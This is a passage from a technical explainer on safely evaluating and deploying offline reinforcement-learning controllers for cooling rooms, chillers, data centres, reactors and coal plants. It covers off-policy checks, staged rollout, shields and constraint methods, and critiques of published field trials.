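| Ask for | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Effective sample size for each policy | It is a few dozen, or a tiny share of the log |
| Share of the policy's actions without support | Any such action could cause serious harm |
| Confidence interval, from data not used to choose the policy | It includes the operators' value, or reflects only differences between training runs |
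| Amount of hidden confounding that would cancel the gain | A small amount would be enough |
| Scores of simple policies under the same estimator | A policy known to be bad beats the operators |

Engineers should count unsupported actions in the states the new policy would reach, as far as they can predict those states. If the cooling room restarts after each shutdown, the always-low policy would take unsupported actions in a third of its steps, compared with 8.3% when counted over the logged steps.

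The usual way to compute a confidence interval is to resample whole runs many times and repeat the estimate, since records within a run are correlated. The final estimate also needs fresh data, because the highest of many estimates is likely to be high partly by chance. If 500 equally good policies had independent estimates with a standard error of 2, the highest would be about 6 too high on average. Komorowski and colleagues guarded against this by testing on data from separate hospitals. These intervals do not account for outcomes missing from the log.

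A sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding measures how wrong the weights would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose 100 equally weighted patients were treated as a new policy would have treated them and 10 died, while mortality under the doctors is 20%. If correcting for an unrecorded variable multiplied the weight of each death by 1.5 and divided the weight of each survivor by 1.5, the policy's estimated mortality would be 15 / (15 + 60), or 20%, and its advantage would disappear. Judging whether a factor of 1.5 is plausible requires knowing what the staff could see but didn't record.

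The easiest check is to compare the learned policy with simple baselines. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) compares its policy with random choice, with always using the most common setting, and with the physicians' own decisions. A plant should add a behaviour clone and at least one policy that its engineers know to be harmful, such as never raising the fan speed. If the estimator ranks the harmful policy above the operators, its scores don't justify running the learned policy.

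## Putting the policy on a live system

Estimates from a log can't rule out harm from actions the log doesn't contain. Engineers therefore hand control to a new policy in stages and check each action it proposes before the equipment carries it out.

### From silent running to full control

In *silent running*, the policy receives live readings and proposes actions while the existing controller keeps running the plant. This exposes practical faults, such as missing readings or slow software. The chiller controller, for example, had to score up to 100,000 candidate actions and choose one within a minute. Zhan and colleagues inspected the data-centre system's proposed actions this way before it controlled any equipment.

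Silent running also shows where the policy departs from current practice. In the cooling room, the always-low policy would choose a different fan setting from the operators in 17.5% of steps, including every step when the room is hot. An engineer reviewing these steps would quickly notice the pattern. But silent running can't show what a low fan setting does in a hot room, because the fan still runs on full.

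Next, the policy recommends actions to operators, who decide whether to take each one. They will usually refuse actions that look dangerous, so good results at this stage are partly due to their judgment. They should record each refusal and the reason for it, because nobody will be there to block such actions once the policy runs without operator approval.

The policy then controls a few units. The rest stay under the old controller and can make up for the policy's mistakes, which protects the plant but also hides problems. If four cooling units under the policy deliver too little cold air, the other seven may work harder and keep the room within its limit. Engineers should check whether this is happening before they extend control, because once the policy runs all 11 units, none will be left under the old controller to compensate.

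Reasonable criteria for each stage are:

| Stage | Move on when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Staff have reviewed the main disagreements, and the software copes with bad readings | Proposals break a hard limit or often lack support in the log |
| Advice | Operators accept most advice, and engineers have dealt with the reasons for refusals | Operators refuse advice on safety grounds |
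| A few units | Readings stay within limits over a range of loads and weather, without extra work by the other units | A breach exceeds its tolerance, or the plant enters unfamiliar conditions |
| Wider control | Savings persist in a fair comparison that includes the hardest season | The same events occur, or equipment or sensors change |

The plant also needs a way to return to the old controller automatically. After such a handover at the chiller sites, someone at Trane had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume. This kept control from switching back and forth while a fault persisted.

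The handover has to come early enough for the old controller to bring the system back to normal. If the cooling-room log contains no temperatures above 28°C, a rule that hands back control at 33°C relies on the old controller in conditions the log doesn't cover. A limit of 28°C keeps the handover within the logged range.

### Hard limits and predicted breaches

A hard action limit is a rule that software checks before sending a command. For example, Luo and colleagues restricted each chiller's temperature setting to between 40°F and 52°F and required at least one cooling tower to run. Such a limit can also depend on the current state. In the cooling room, the rule "full fan whenever the room is hot" would prevent every shutdown in the example. The rule requires no data on low fan in a hot room, but it does need a working thermometer, so a plant should check critical limits against a second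 sensor.

Enforcing a limit on a future reading requires a forecast. The chiller controller averaged the predictions of its ten networks and added one standard deviation as a safety margin. If the limit was 45°F and the networks predicted an average water temperature of 44.7°F, with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the controller would treat the prediction as 45.2°F and reject the action.

This filter works only if the forecasts are right. In the trials, the controller stayed within most sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did.

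### Constrained optimisation with a multiplier

DeepThermal, the coal-plant system, applies its safety limit during training. It alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy to maximise: expected reward − λ × (expected constraint cost − limit)
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η × (expected constraint cost − limit))

Both expectations are discounted totals, and η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty for breaches. When the policy is within the limit, λ falls, but never below zero.

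Suppose an engineer removes the shutdown penalty from the cooling room's reward, gives each shutdown a constraint cost of 1 and sets the limit at 0.05. The always-low policy has an expected discounted cost of 0.338, so with η at 1, λ rises by 0.288 per update. As an earlier section showed, full fan becomes the better choice in a hot room once the shutdown penalty exceeds about 13.9. λ passes that value after 49 updates.

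The new policy has no shutdowns, so λ falls by 0.05 per update until always-low becomes the better choice again. If the learner finds the exact best policy each time, it keeps switching between the two policies, and always-low is the current policy in about 15% of updates. The average over all updates meets the limit, but a team that stopped training while always-low was the current policy would install a policy at nearly seven times the limit. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that multiplier methods often work well but can't guarantee safety at any given time.

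The example also assumed that the learner knows the cost of low fan in a hot room. The operators' log contains no shutdowns, so a model trained on it would probably predict a cost of zero for every policy. The multiplier would then stay at zero and the limit would have no effect.

Zhan and colleagues tested DeepThermal's method on a simulated half-cheetah, using the force applied at its joints as the cost. The total cost stayed below each of the three limits they tried. However, every record in that dataset includes a cost, whereas a plant log may have no examples of the harm that matters most.

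### Shields

A *shield* blocks any action that carries too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state. Most shields need a model with known probabilities. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a log instead:

1. Engineers list the unsafe states and the transitions that are possible from each state.
2. The method estimates the probability of each transition from the log and puts an interval around it, which is wider when there are fewer records.
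3. For each action, it calculates the highest risk that the intervals allow, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards.
4. It blocks actions whose risk reaches a threshold, and trains the policy on the rest. For state-action pairs with very few records, the new policy keeps the old policy's action probabilities, after removing any blocked actions.

The margin on each side of an estimate is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of records of the state-action pair and δ is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong. With no records of low fan in a hot room, the interval covers almost every probability, so the shield treats a shutdown as nearly certain and blocks the action.

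The shield is less useful for rare hazards. In the earlier example, the log has 10,000 clean records of low fan in a normal room, where the possible hazard is a fire. With δ at 1%, the upper bound on the fire risk is 1.6% per step, so a threshold of 1% would block the most common action in the log, while a threshold of 20% would allow it. Low fan stops being worthwhile at a risk of one in 50,000, and lowering the bound to that level would take about 6.6 billion clean records. By the rule of three, about 150,000 would be enough at 95% confidence. Galesloot and colleagues chose the shield's formula for its simplicity and note that other methods can give narrower intervals.

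If the engineers don't list fire as a possible outcome, the shield assigns it a probability of zero. The guarantee therefore depends on their list as well as the log.

The shield also doesn't account for risks already taken. Suppose the log had plenty of data on low fan in a hot room and the threshold were 25%. One low-fan step followed by full fan carries a 20% risk of a shutdown, so the shield would allow low fan at every hot step. Over ten such steps, the chance of a shutdown would be 89%.

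Hamel-De le Court and colleagues address this problem with a risk budget for the whole run. Suppose the budget is 5% and an action carries an immediate 2% risk. If nothing goes wrong, about 3.1% remains after the first such action and 1.1% after the second, so the shield blocks a third. They also show that shields built on single estimates, without intervals, can allow unsafe policies.

Galesloot and colleagues tested their shield on four small problems, repeating each test 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest problem, a maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run. Industrial plants with dozens of continuous readings have far more states than that.

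### Guards against unfamiliar conditions

A controller can also reject or penalise actions that look unlike anything in the log. The newest evidence from the process industries, *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, concerns the start-up of a simulated polymer reactor. The log contains 100 start-ups by conventional controllers with different settings. Every half hour, the learned controller searches for the action with the highest value of:

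μ − κ × σ − a small penalty for changing the settings

Here μ is the predicted total reward if the old controllers take over after this action, and σ is the model's uncertainty. The model is a *Gaussian process*, so σ grows with distance from the data.

Without the uncertainty penalty, 13 of 15 start-ups failed. In the failed runs, the controller raised the coolant to 400 K, although the log only covered coolant temperatures from 340 to 345 K, and the reactor overheated to more than 550 K. Far from the data, the model's prediction reverts to the average reward in the log, which can be higher than an accurate prediction for a familiar action. With κ set to 3, none of the 15 runs failed, and even the lowest total reward, 13,398, was higher than the 12,327 of the best logged start-up.

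A second version of the model predicted held-out records just as well but needed a much stronger penalty. It failed in 12 of 15 runs with κ at 0.25, and with κ at up to 2 it typically stayed outside the range of the data after the first 20 hours. The first version had no failures with κ at 0.5 or above. Prediction accuracy therefore did not indicate how strong the penalty had to be.

The team chose the value of 3 using the same three sequences of measurement noise that it used for the reported results. All runs also began from the same state, and none included equipment changes or outside disturbances.

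HOFLON, the earlier version of this controller, uses a separate network to penalise unfamiliar actions. Durkin and colleagues report that HOFLON beat IQL on the reactor start-up and on a change of paper grade. In the newer tests, removing the penalty caused four failures in 15 runs.

### Correcting actions with a convex cost model

A safeguard can also adjust an action instead of rejecting it. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, train a network to predict a cost from the state and action. Its design makes the cost *convex* in the action, meaning that the curve has no separate dips in which a search could get stuck. At each step, the controller moves the policy's action downhill:

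corrected action = proposed action − step size × slope of the cost

Suppose the predicted cost of a fan speed a is (a − 0.7)², and the policy proposes 0.3. The slope there is −0.8, so one gradient descent step with a step size of 0.25 raises the fan speed to 0.5.

On three simulated reactor tasks, the correction raised behaviour cloning's average score from 39.5 to 71.3, on a scale where 0 is the worst logged run and 100 the best. IQL's average barely changed, from 92.0 to 92.3. During start-up, IQL's average fell slightly, but its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

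The convex network predicted costs less accurately than an ordinary one (an average error of 2.20 versus 0.47), but it gave better control. The ordinary network's predictions changed little when the action changed, much like those of the early chiller models.

The cost function in these tests measured the distance from the target temperature and polymer concentration. Moving towards the targets faster also made some runs overshoot, and a reactor can become dangerous before it reaches a correct target. The method therefore needs a cost function that measures the danger itself, and a log that contains examples of that danger.

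Of the safeguards described here, only hard limits can work without the log:

| Safeguard | Source of its information | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard action limits | Engineers' knowledge | Hazards that nobody thought of, and faulty sensors |
| Filter on predicted breaches | A model trained on the log | Breaches the model doesn't predict, or that come after its forecast ends |
| Multiplier on constraint cost | Costs in the log | Harms with no recorded cases |
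| Shield | The log, plus lists of unsafe states and possible transitions | Outcomes missing from the lists |
| Penalty for unfamiliar actions | The range of the log | Hazards of familiar actions |
| Convex correction | Costs in the log | Dangers the cost doesn't measure |

### The chiller trials

The chiller controller ran at a university and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, and the learned and old controllers alternated daily. Luo and colleagues grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

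Alternating the controllers daily is a strong design for measuring energy use. Both run in the same season and with the same gradual wear, and because a week has an odd number of days, each runs on every day of the week once every two weeks. The team had tuned the old controller before the trials, so the savings might be larger at an ordinary site.

The design is weaker as a safety test because the learned controller never ran for more than a day at a time, so the old controller would keep interrupting any problem that took several days to build up. Each controller also ran for only about 45 days per site, in mild seasons. Savings were smaller in warm weather and at high loads, when the equipment runs near full capacity and the controller has fewer options.

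DeepMind and Google developed the controller, and Trane supplied the one it was tested against. Employees of all three companies wrote the paper, and no outside group ran the comparison.

The results are also only partly evidence for offline learning, because the system was retrained daily on live data. Savings grew during the trial, which the team suggests could be due to more data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather.

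### The data-centre trials

The data-centre system is a better test of learning from past logs. It ran for more than 2,000 hours between January and December 2024, with no reported breach of a temperature limit. The data centre's operator first allowed it to control four cooling units in each of two server rooms, then six, and finally all 11 in one room and all ten in the other. The table shows the energy used by the cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by the servers:

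| | Existing controllers (May) | Four units (May) | Six units (September) | All units (October–November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 4.42, 4.32 | 3.62, 3.68, 3.63 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| Room B | 6.03, 6.04 | 5.16, 5.18, 5.19 | 5.06 | 4.85 |
| Length of each run | 6.5 to 7.5 hours | 6.5 to 7.5 hours | 6 days | 24 hours in A, 55 in B |

These figures correspond to savings of 14 to 21% in the energy used by the units that blow cold air into the rooms. Those units use a small part of the total energy, so the saving with all of them under control equals about 1% of the energy the servers use.

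The policy saved fan power partly by opening the water valves wider, which could have shifted work to the pumps and chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in pump speed or incoming water temperature when the policy took over.

The comparison used time windows with similar server loads. Matching on load removes one difference, but choosing the windows still takes judgment, and other conditions may differ between them. The largest savings come from comparing autumn runs with a few hours in May. Plots from the days just before and after the policy took full control also show a clear drop, so the season is unlikely to explain the whole saving.

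In a longer test in Room B, the policy controlled four units for 14 days, and the existing controllers ran them for the next 14. The policy used less energy at every level of server load. A longer run can expose slow problems that daily alternation would interrupt. But each method was tested in only one period, so a change in the weather or equipment between the two periods could affect the result.

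The operating time is short for a safety claim. If breaches occurred independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would rule out a rate above about one every 667 hours, or four weeks. The full-control runs in the table total 79 hours, which would rule out only rates above about one every 26 hours. The team acknowledges that temperature penalties in the reward may not ensure safety under unusual conditions.

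Global Data Solutions, a company that supported the live experiments, helped to fund the work and employed four of the 13 authors.

### The testbed comparison

The data centre would not allow tests of rival methods, so Zhan and colleagues compared them on the small rig they had used for the reward tests, with the same 22°C limit. Each method ran for six hours at low, medium and high load. The rivals included the unit's own controller, a controller that plans with a linear model, IQL, CQL, FISOR (a specialised safe offline method) and CCA (an older data-centre method).

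CQL and CCA used less energy but broke the temperature limit, which the team considered unacceptable. CCA's failure is unsurprising because it builds on DDPG, the online method that failed on fixed data in the 2019 experiments, and here CCA learned from a log instead of a simulator. CQL's failure is more informative because CQL is designed for offline use. It also failed on simulated insulin dosing, although it did well in simulated buildings.

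The paper also describes the team's method as the most energy-efficient at every load. This conflicts with the lower energy use of CQL and CCA, unless the claim covers only methods that kept within the limit. The safety result is clearer, since the team's method had no breaches. Still, these were single six-hour runs on one machine. The rig's log was also more varied than the data centre's, which should have made the task easier for all the offline methods.

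### The coal-plant tests

DeepThermal has the widest reported deployment, in four large Chinese power plants, but the published field evidence for it is the most limited. Zhan and colleagues report three tests at one of the plants, in Nanning, each lasting 1 to 1.5 hours. Human operators adjusted the plant according to the system's recommendations, so the tests belong to the advice stage.

Combustion efficiency rose from its starting value by a maximum of 0.52% at a load of 270 megawatts, 0.31% at 290 megawatts and 0.48% at 310 megawatts. Nitrogen oxide levels stayed fairly stable. The carbon left in the ash, the oxygen in the flue gas and the exhaust temperature all fell, which supports the claim that the coal burned more completely.

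The tests compare each hour only with its own beginning, not with a matching period under the operators' usual decisions. Taking the largest increase also exaggerates the effect. Suppose efficiency had not changed, but minute-by-minute readings varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The highest of 60 readings would still be about 0.23 points above the average. The team developed the system at JD Technology. The paper gives no comparable results for the other three plants.

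### Filling gaps with new data

Once a policy is running, it can collect data that the old log lacks. The chiller controller tried an exploratory action in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day. The filter on predicted breaches still applied to these actions. The controller usually penalised actions on which its networks disagreed, but when exploring it reversed that penalty to favour promising actions with uncertain results.

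Luo and colleagues came to prefer the learned controller's own data because of this variety. They suspected that the old controller's fixed rules tied its settings too closely to conditions, and exploration breaks such links. If software picks some actions at random and records the probability of each, the data also help with hidden confounding and make off-policy evaluation more reliable.

The filter on predicted breaches makes exploration safer, but it misses any breach the model fails to predict. If the model wrongly predicts that low fan is safe in a hot room, the filter allows it. The room is hot for about 24 five-minute steps a day, so a 5% exploration rate would allow roughly one such trial a day. If each trial had a one-in-five chance of causing a shutdown, the first shutdown would come after about four days on average.

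Showing that low fan is safe would take much longer. The acceptable risk derived earlier is about one in 540 per step, so by the rule of three the controller would need around 1,600 trials without a failure, or nearly four years at this rate. A safer approach is to lower the fan speed slightly while the room is only just too warm, with staff present and a separate interlock ready to restore full speed. If the room recovers reliably, engineers can allow a slightly lower speed. They should not explore at all where one wrong action could cause serious damage.

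*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a controller for an industrial distillation column that learned first from historical operation and then online. Other projects still begin with a model of the process. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) describes a policy trained away from the plant, with a conventional controller as a guide, to avoid dangerous trial and error. The first actions on the real equipment then test both the process model and the policy, so this approach needs the same staged rollout.
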